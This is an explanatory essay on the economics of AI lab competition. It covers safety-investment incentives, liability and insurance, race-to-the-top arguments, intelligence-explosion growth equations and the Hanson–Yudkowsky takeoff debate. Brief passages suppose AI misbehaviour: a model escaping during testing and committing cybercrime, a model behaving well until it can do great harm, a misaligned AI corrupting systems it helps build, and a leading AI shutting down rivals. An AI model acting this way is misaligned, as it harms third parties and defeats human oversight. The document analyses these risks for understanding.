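Accidents far smaller than a catastrophe also cost money, and customers will pay to avoid them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a lab that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with travelers. The chatbot saves them money, but if it gives a traveler bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

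More safety training makes such accidents rarer. In Tsoy's model, a business's cost of producing each unit is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the effective amount of safety training data, $a$ is what the cost would be with a perfectly trained model, $b$ measures how expensive poor training is, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in Fudenberg and Koh's model) measures how quickly more data helps. The lab decides how much safety training to do, bargains with each business over its fee, and then the businesses can add training of their own before they compete for customers.

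In the main version of the model, the lab pays nothing when an accident happens. It still invests in safety, because a safer model saves its customers money and the lab can bargain for a share of the savings.

Competition between the businesses generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. Suppose five businesses sell fairly similar products, at 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Tsoy's formulas then imply that cutting one business's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that business as to the industry. If doubling the data halves the cost of accidents, each business aims for about 1.5 times as much safety training as the industry would choose jointly. In a patent race, the same rivalry makes firms hurry instead.

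More competition can still reduce safety training overall, because it also leaves each business fewer sales to spread the cost over. In the same example, going from two businesses to five lowers each one's target by about 17 percent, though the target stays above what the industry would choose.

The lab may invest too little, since it keeps only part of the value it creates. Suppose it bargains for half the savings and charges a flat subscription. Suppose also that its customers do some training themselves, and that the lab has to quadruple its safety data to make the data twice as useful to them. The lab then collects a quarter of the data that would maximize everyone's combined profit. The customers would pay the lab to do more, but each negotiates separately, and none wants to pay for an improvement that its rivals will also enjoy. The lab invests even less if it charges by the amount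 of text processed instead of a flat subscription.

Labs do use safety to sell. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. But Tsoy's model covers only frequent, lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so its mechanism doesn't easily apply to them.

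If a business would lose $1 billion in a catastrophe, a lab that lowers the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point reduces the business's expected loss by $1 million. But the business gets this benefit even if it buys from a cheaper rival, and one customer's purchase rarely changes how a lab behaves, so it has almost no reason to pay extra for the careful lab's product. Customers do have a reason to pay more for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, because only the people who use it benefit.

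Trout similarly distinguishes product accidents, which hurt customers, from accidents that hurt third parties. An AI coding tool that brings down a customer's systems causes a product accident. A model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes harms people who aren't the lab's customers. Customers can punish a lab for product accidents by leaving, though this works less well when they can't tell how safe a model is. Trout also reviews research in which firms have less incentive to protect their reputations as the number of competitors grows.

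Some of the work that customers pay for may also reduce the more serious risks from future models. A model that takes actions nobody asked for is a bad product now and could be a serious threat once it is more capable. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as models get more autonomy and access to real systems, and expects it to affect investors through lawsuits and tighter regulation. On that view, demand for control should rise as models become more capable. The demand should rise most for preventing failures that customers can notice in ordinary use, because a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do great harm would give them no reason to switch to a competitor beforehand.

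### Liability and insurance

The law can make a lab pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. If courts hold a lab responsible for everything its models do, the lab gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Anthropic has already paid for harm to third parties. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance didn't cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. So a lab can bear more of the cost of accidents than the lab in Tsoy's main model does.

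But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, because bankruptcy caps its loss at $100 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent five times that amount in expected damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of this effect, including one on drilling in which compulsory insurance helped.

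Insurance makes a lab pay for the risk of a disaster every year, before any disaster happens. A more careful lab pays a lower premium, if the insurer can tell that it is more careful. Insurers can also refuse to cover reckless behavior, and they can fund safety research that no single company would pay for. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. But a lab that knows its insurer will pay has less reason to be careful, so insurance makes the world safer only if the insurer's monitoring reduces risk by more than its coverage increases it.

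Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance, which would cover only 2 percent of the losses from a trillion-dollar disaster. The biggest labs could pay that much themselves. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Insurance would therefore add little to the damages such a lab could pay from its own assets. Trout instead expects insurers to help by monitoring the labs closely, pooling the cost of safety research and correcting the labs' optimism.

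Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company files before selling shares to the public, lists among its risks harm so large that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Insurers are pulling back even from smaller risks. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions for AI are spreading through general liability and professional policies. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes government measures to build up a market for AI insurance. The lack of cover could make companies more or less cautious. A company without cover pays for its own accidents, which gives it more reason to avoid them, but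 it also has no insurer checking its precautions or rewarding better ones.

Trout concludes that insurers won't restrain frontier labs much unless governments intervene, and proposes requiring labs to insure against catastrophic accidents through a specialized insurer that they might own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the argument favors Trout's own industry. Trout acknowledges that nobody can buy commercial insurance against human extinction, but hopes that precautions against lesser disasters would also make extinction less likely, to the extent that they share causes.

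A lab can also lose customers and political support after an accident that doesn't bankrupt it, even if the accident happened at another lab. Ortutay reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Every lab therefore has an interest in its rivals' safety. But each lab would bear only part of the damage that its own accident did to the industry's reputation, so Trout counts shared reputation among the problems that labs can't solve by acting alone.

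### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a careful lab can also make its competitors more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this the "Race to the Top," which means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. Amodei says the phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

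Recruitment is the main force for caution in Amodei's account. Many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei compares all this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says people underestimate it because it is implicit and decentralized.

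In the two-lab example, the argument is that caution itself helps a lab win. A fast lab with a careful rival had an 80 percent chance of first place. If recruits and customers who prefer the careful lab lowered that chance to 57 percent, each lab would do better by being careful whatever its rival did, even with a danger of only 10 percent. If the chance fell only to 60 percent, both would still race. Attracting talent can therefore end the race only if it cancels most of the advantage of speed. Published safety techniques encourage caution in a different way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, anything that makes safety advance faster lowers the level of danger at which firms will pace.

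Amodei's evidence is personal hiring experience, and Amodei runs the company that the argument favors. The mechanism is still plausible for practices that candidates can observe and competitors can easily copy. It is less plausible for slowing down, because a lab that does so loses some of its lead and may lose the prize. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic itself told investors that delaying or withholding a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships.

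Amodei says a lab can more easily get others to adopt safer practices when it leads the field, though it can still do so to some extent from behind. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field." A lab that follows this strategy therefore has a safety reason to race as well as a commercial one. It does good on balance only if the practices it spreads remove more danger than its speed adds, and Amodei estimates neither.

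Amodei also doesn't claim that the race to the top is enough. In the essay, he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and proposes legislation to limit the pace of development across the industry, along with some voluntary first steps by Anthropic. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own AI.

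## The case that AI doing AI research makes a lead grow

If AI can do the research that improves AI, the prize gap could become very large. A lab slightly ahead would have slightly better automated researchers, which could widen its lead.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed building a machine with the intelligence of a great scientist, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and would be "cheap at the price." In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design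 a better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

But a better machine may also be harder to improve. If each improvement takes more intelligence to find than the last one supplied, the process dies out. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) therefore asks about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction fades if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, but keeps growing until something stops it if the average is more than one.

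People who expect a return below 1 point out that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each equal improvement. A return slightly above 1 would resemble the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvest what they discover. Yudkowsky expects a return far above 1, partly because evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get to *Homo erectus* from earlier ancestors. People have also developed all their science without being able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that what is hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, and vice versa, so the history of the brain is weak evidence of how much a lab would have to invest in the next improvement.

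### The research equation

When AI does the research, progress in AI software accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, the whole endless series adds up to eight months.

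Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a more general version, which comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the amount of research labor and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time repeat some of each other's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles the pace of progress. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 52 percent.

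The exponent $\beta$ (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate for the same workforce by 29 percent. To keep efficiency growing at the same rate, a lab needs $2^{\beta/\lambda}$ times as much research labor after each doubling, or about 1.8 times with these values.

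A lab with human researchers has to hire that extra labor. A lab with fully automated research gets it from the software, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. It needed 1.8 times the labor and got 2 times, so progress accelerates. If $C$ is the lab's compute, then $L = CA$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

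The proportional growth rate is now $\delta C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises as $A$ rises if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

From here on, $r$ means the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $r$ stays above 1, full automation leads to a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Ord instead uses $r$ for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$. Both exceed 1 when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, but their values can otherwise differ. For example, when $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3.

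Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.6 and that the first doubling after full automation takes 12 months.

| $\beta$ | $r$ | Second doubling | First ten doublings | Efficiency becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 13.3 months | 200 months | Never |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 90 months | After 179 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 9.7 months | 56 months | After 64 months |

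With $r$ at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 12/(1 − 0.933), or about 179 months. With $r$ at 2, each takes 0.812 times as long, and the total is about 64 months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 120 months with $r$ at 1 and about 90 months with $r$ at 1.2, so an $r$ slightly above 1 makes only a modest difference for years.

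The rate of acceleration depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, so $r$ alone doesn't determine it. If $\lambda$ were 0.2 and $\beta$ were 0.1, $r$ would again be 2, but each doubling would take 0.933 times as long as the last, as in the example where $r$ is 1.2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of $r$ above 1 for three areas of AI research, though two of the three ranges extend well below 1.

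Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring research labor as a single total, because that implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that can only partly substitute for each other. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads a fixed amount of compute across more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own $r$, and the acceleration sustains itself only if both are above 1.

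This makes an explosion harder to achieve than the single equation implies. Chan and colleagues point out that the same flaw can also make the equation overstate the difficulty. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, an improvement in ability adds more to a lab's research than a count of AI workers would suggest.

### How long each cycle takes

Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects AI to become infinitely efficient, since a model can describe part of an explosion well and fail before the end. But Ord also argues that the standard equation makes growth toward infinity look too easy. In that equation, progress depends on a power of $A$, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at some date. If progress is instead proportional to $A \log A$, efficiency eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date.

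A bigger problem is that the equation treats improvement as continuous. A lab has to develop an improvement, and often train a new model, before it has better AI researchers. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Suppose each cycle takes six months and adds the square of current efficiency. Starting at 1, efficiency rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after two and a half years. If the same rule worked continuously, efficiency would be infinite after six months. With cycles of a fixed length, efficiency never becomes infinite, because a lab can complete only a finite number of cycles by any date and each adds a finite amount. Efficiency could become infinite only if the cycles shortened fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

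Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows how much cycle time affects the speed of growth. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction took two minutes to double because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied at that rate on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

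It is unclear how short an AI research cycle can get. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Forethought replies that labs can use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a lab could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more powerful. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

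Ord thinks cycle times will probably reach a floor. Improvements to the software around a model may take seconds, but they would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced slower human work, then settle into a very fast exponential, and then level off near some limit.

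### What a lead turns into

A lab deciding how hard to race has more reason to care about how far ahead of its rivals it would be than about when software efficiency would theoretically become infinite. Suppose two labs have equal compute and follow the path in the earlier table, but one is always three months behind. The next table shows how many times as efficient the leader's software is as the follower's.

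| $r$ | When the second lab automates | Four years after the leader automated | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1.2 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.78 | 6.7 |

With $r$ at 2, a 17 percent advantage becomes nearly sevenfold in five years, like having almost seven times as many chips to run AI workers on. With $r$ at 1.2, it grows only to 28 percent. So a lead grows when $r$ is above 1, but $r$ has to be well above 1 for the lead to grow much within a few years.

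The second lab stays three months behind, but the efficiency gap widens because each three months brings more progress. A three-month lead makes the leading lab 19 percent more efficient than the second when efficiency doubles every year, and eight times as efficient when it doubles every month. The gap can widen this way without efficiency heading toward infinity, so Ord's objection doesn't affect most of the argument about leads.

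A lead can grow even if AI progress doesn't sustain itself. If automation made research ten times as fast, a lab that automated three months before its rival would make 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. A three-month lead would then be worth more than nine months at the earlier pace.

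A lab can also gain ground with more compute. In the research equation, a lab with twice as many chips as an equally efficient rival improves 52 percent faster. If both labs start level in efficiency and have fully automated workforces, the lab with more chips is 2.9 times as efficient as its rival after three years if $r$ is 1, and 38 times as efficient if $r$ is 2. A lab that expects such a feedback loop therefore has a reason to buy more chips than its current customers will pay for, and to use more of them for research.

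More efficient software doesn't bring in proportionally more revenue, but a large advantage in ability could widen the prize gap. In the two-lab example, a wider gap was enough to make careful labs race, even though the prizes' total didn't change. A loop that turned a small lead into a large one could therefore make careful labs race too.

In the extreme case, even a small lead lets the winner take everything. Yudkowsky describes a leader whose nearest competitor is only seven days behind. A burst of progress then puts the leading AI so far ahead that it can shut its competitors down or limit their growth. Chan and colleagues worry about states as well as companies, because an intelligence explosion could make a modest military lead decisive. Rivals that foresaw this might attack first.

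If labs expect a lead to become permanent, they have the most reason to race before AI starts doing AI research, while their ranking can still change. In the patent-race model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, a follower that foresees it can't catch up quits immediately. A clear leader might then have time to be careful, but only if it could be sure it was ahead.

The loop also increases how much progress a lab loses by taking precautions. Suppose a research cycle takes 30 days of AI work and 10 days of human review. Skipping the review would make the lab a third faster. If the AI later needs only five days, skipping the review would make the lab three times as fast. Yudkowsky similarly expects a project that checks the safety of every change its AI makes to itself to be at a significant disadvantage against less restrained competitors.

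Less oversight could also make the research more dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that people who withdraw from AI research lose the opportunity and the expertise to catch mistakes in it. A misaligned AI (one with aims that its developers didn't intend) could corrupt the systems it helps to build. A lab that saw these dangers clearly might hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, an explosion would raise both the growth that a lab gives up by pacing and the hazard of racing, so its effect on the lab's choice between them depends on which rises more.

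### Whether rivals can keep up

The argument so far assumes that each lab learns only from its own research. Yudkowsky asks why, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead. His answer is that countries also learn from each other. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. The ancestors of humans did keep pulling ahead of chimpanzees, because chimpanzees had no way to acquire those ancestors' genes.

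Labs can learn from each other more easily than species can. A rival can read what the leader publishes, hire its researchers, or train a model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate centered partly on whether gains would stay within one project. In 2013 Yudkowsky still leaned toward a single winner, but he acknowledged that chess programs had improved faster after their developers began sharing code, which he took as evidence for the other side.

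A lead can still grow when a rival copies every advance, if copying always takes the same time. A rival that copies every advance after three months is in the same position as the second lab in the table. For the gap in ability to stay constant, the copying time has to fall in proportion to the doubling time. If efficiency doubles every month instead of every year, a rival that used to take three months has to copy each advance in about a week.

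Copying the leader could also become harder. Labs use their newest systems internally before they release them, and outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. Researchers who change jobs may know less about discoveries that AI made. Yudkowsky compares an ordinary innovation to a novel, which earns its author more when many people can buy it. But an AI project might gain more by keeping a powerful discovery secret, especially if it could quickly use the discovery to advance its own research.

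Rivals may not need to copy much from the leader if all the labs automate AI research at nearly the same time. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reporting that they use AI in much of their research and coding, so no lab is alone in automating this work, and automation is arriving gradually. If two labs automate fully a week apart while efficiency doubles once a year, the leader's advantage is only 1.3 percent. If efficiency doubled every day, the leader would be ahead by a factor of 128. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead becomes large only if progress gets closer to daily doubling, or if the leader finds something that its rival can't.

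A rival can also catch up when the leader runs out of room to improve. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, and the available training data. If both labs face the same ceiling, the follower reaches it three months after the leader, and the gap in ability closes. The leader then keeps an advantage only if it has used its temporary lead to secure something its rival can't copy, such as long customer contracts, a larger supply of chips, or the power to stop the rival from continuing.

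## Hanson's case that faster growth would spread across the economy

Robin Hanson expects machines to make the world economy grow far faster than it ever has. But he expects the growth to come from many firms that trade with and copy each other, so that no single lab outgrows the rest. If he is right, AI could bring vast total returns while the first lab to reach a capability earns little more than the second.

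### Why most inventions don't speed up growth

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, analyzes growth as a market for investment. Technology determines how many projects are worth funding, and human nature determines how much people will save to fund them. People are impatient, and people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. They therefore ask for a return of

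$$R = \rho + a\,g$$

where $\rho$ is their impatience (about 3 percent a year), $g$ is the growth of consumption per person, and $a$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With $g$ at 2 percent and $a$ at 1, they ask for 5 percent.

Investors keep only a fraction $i$ of what their projects produce, because others copy or benefit from them. If the world devotes a share $s$ of its capital to making more capital, population grows at rate $n$, and $a$ is 1, Hanson's equations imply that the economy grows at

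$$G = \frac{s(\rho - n)}{i - s}$$

Hanson assumed that $i$ was 50 percent and estimated that $s$ was 34 percent in 1995, which gives growth of 3.4 percent a year. If $s$ rose to 45 percent, growth would be 14 percent, and at 49 percent it would be 78 percent. The economy therefore has a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to save more, and impatience keeps returns low. In the fast mode, saving is already near its maximum, the world's wealth limits investment, and returns can rise as technology improves.

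Hanson estimated that saving had risen from 34 percent of the ceiling in 1825 to 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. A straight line through those figures reaches the ceiling near 2150. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the line was based on three usable data points, and Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was weak.

The result about spillovers is less fragile. With $a$ at 1, the economy can reach the fast mode only if $i$ is below 1, which means that investors don't keep all the gains from their investments and other people benefit on balance. If AI projects harmed others more than they helped them, this model would rule out the explosive growth Hanson has in mind.

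It also requires a technology that improves almost everything. Growth in the model depends on the return to the worst project that anyone still funds, and a few excellent projects don't change that return. Those projects may not make investors rich either, because firms race to start them. Suppose a service costs $1 billion to launch at any time. It would be worth $1 billion if launched today, and that value grows 3 percent a year while the interest rate is 5 percent. A firm with the sole right to launch the service would wait about 31 years, until it was worth $2.5 billion. That right would be worth about $330 million today. If anyone can launch the service and latecomers earn nothing, some firm launches it today and makes no profit.

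Hanson calls this burning up the excess return. The same waste occurs in Loury's patent races, and in both cases it depends on there being little benefit to arriving second.

Bottlenecks also limit what one technology can do. Hanson's example is electricity, which would remain fairly expensive even if generating it cost almost nothing, because most of the price is for delivery. In 1998 he thought it unlikely that any single invention could quickly push the world into the fast mode.

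### When machines do most of the jobs

Machines that can replace human labor come closest to meeting Hanson's conditions, since almost every project uses labor. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models an economy that produces

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}$$

Here $A$ is the general level of technology, $L$ is labor, $M$ is ordinary computers and $K$ is all other capital, including education. The exponents are the weights of the three inputs in production. Labor can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost more than people, so nobody builds any. The economy then grows at

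$$G_{\text{before}} = \frac{g_A + \alpha n + \gamma d}{1-\beta-\gamma}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology and $d$ is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Once the machines are cheap enough to build, their numbers can rise as fast as the economy demands, and growth becomes

$$G_{\text{after}} = \frac{g_A + (\alpha+\gamma)\,d}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}$$

Hanson sets the weights of labor, other capital and computers at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. He assumes that technology improves 1 percent a year, population grows 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Growth is then 4.3 percent a year before machines replace people and 45 percent afterward, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

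The tenfold increase has two sources. Falling computer prices now make labor cheaper too, which multiplies the numerator by five. The economy can also reinvest its output in making workers, which halves the denominator. The result depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If they stopped falling, the formula would give 4.3 percent growth after the transition as well. If computation per dollar grows by 37 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the formula gives about 41 percent.

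Wages rise at first, by 2.8 percent a year in Hanson's example, because jobs complement each other and better machines in some jobs make people more valuable in the rest. Once a machine can do a person's job, no employer will pay the person more than the machine costs, so wages fall with computer prices, halving every two years. Hanson warns that wages could fall below what people need to live on. The income of people who own a fixed share of the economy's capital would grow 45 percent a year. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labor keeps a weight of 0.05, wages keep rising and output doubles every 27 months.

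The gains in this model spread across firms and owners of capital, but not necessarily across the whole population. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) also finds explosive growth without long-run wage gains, though its wages stagnate rather than collapse as they do in this model.

Hanson also models machines taking over jobs one at a time. If people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, and output per person grows 22 percent a year, machines can go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters in four years.

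These versions assume that faster growth doesn't speed up invention. In another version, where technology improves with production experience, moving about one percentage point of weight from people to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes newer models of explosive growth for being this sensitive, since returns slightly below a critical value bring growth back to normal and returns slightly above it send output to infinity. The criticism doesn't apply to the 45 percent figure, because Hanson assumed diminishing returns throughout to get it.

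Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* estimates a similar growth rate by a different method. It uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labor were free, and gets roughly one doubling a year.

### Growth in eras

Hanson's third argument draws on the history of economic growth and doesn't depend on how machines work. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he fits curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Three eras of steady growth fit the data well.

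| Era | Output doubles every | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The last doubling time is shorter than the actual figure of about 15 years because the fitted transition to industry is still under way. Output grew more than a hundred times as fast in each era as in the one before. If another era brought a similar jump, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

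The fit is much less informative about when the next era would begin. If the industrial era lasts as many doublings as the earlier ones, the next should begin around 2067, 2075 or 2120, but a different way of counting puts it in 1976 or 1996. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message from the same month as the essay that pointed to 2150, Hanson wrote that the transition might come within about 50 years and bring a doubling time between one month and four years. He also tested his curves by fitting them only to data from before 1900. A version with four simple exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred three-era version, which produces the doubling time of about two weeks, predicted 22-fold growth.

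Two transitions between economic eras are also a very small sample to extrapolate from. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that the record could reflect continuous acceleration instead of separate eras.

Who gains from a jump in growth depends more on where it happened than on its size. Farming and industry each changed large parts of the world together. Hanson explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that most innovations are small gains from builders and users, so a large system with many parts improves smoothly, and the world economy most smoothly of all. The exceptions were innovations that changed nearly everything, and he thinks the next would have to relieve the shortage of human time and attention. In rich countries, about two thirds of income goes directly to wages.

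### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world, first on a blog in late 2008 and then in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for a sudden explosion in one AI's power. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with industrialization, in which gears led to steam engines and then to railroads over decades, with no single moment when it happened. Yudkowsky expected the change from AI to be extremely fast.

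Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to keep improving the tools it uses to make tools until it can take over whole industries. He compared it with computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's group, which built tools for its own work in the 1960s but never got far ahead of everyone else. A firm that buys most of what it needs, and whose rivals can buy or copy what it makes, grows about as fast as its market.

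After ChatGPT appeared, Hanson restated the argument in *AI Risk, Again* on Overcoming Bias. For one small project to overtake the world, it would have to stumble on a single extremely potent innovation and keep others from using that innovation while the project grew. Its AI would also have to be far smarter than its rivals at almost everything, manage an enormous organization, and have its own plans and goals. Hanson accepts that this is logically possible but thinks people consider it far too likely, given that ventures and innovations have almost always been tiny compared with the world economy.

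Hanson wrote in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each rare. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three occurring together would be one in a thousand. But a reader replied that the first two go together, since an AI able to improve itself would bring both. If so, the chance would be closer to one in a hundred.

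Yudkowsky also replies that a project might need only a few insights to get ahead in every area at once, just as a limited set of changes to the brain gave humans an advantage over chimpanzees at nearly everything. The project's discoveries might also be of little use to an AI with a different design, which would make them hard to sell even if it wanted to.

Both men were wrong about some of AI's development since 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores their predictions, starting with Cyc, an attempt to build intelligence by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson thought it was promising, and Yudkowsky correctly doubted it. Hanson also guessed that copying human brains into computers was the best route to advanced machine intelligence within a century. Language models got much further by learning from text. A single training method gave them broad abilities, which fits Yudkowsky's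 emphasis on general intelligence better than Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

Labs don't buy and sell pieces of each other's models, although Hanson's view of trade suggests they would. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* explains that most models learn from nearly the same text and know the same things, so combining them would gain little. This explanation partly defends Hanson's view. Knowledge has spread between labs, but more through shared data and methods than through trade.

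The AI industry's structure looks more like what Hanson described than what Yudkowsky did. Progress has come from many improvements plus enormous spending, several labs have stayed close together, and rivals with open-weight models trail by months. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalized faster and earlier than he had argued it would. Even the four largest builders of data centers together spend well under 1 percent of world output a year. This evidence doesn't settle what will happen once AI does most AI research, which is when Yudkowsky expects one project to pull far ahead of the others.

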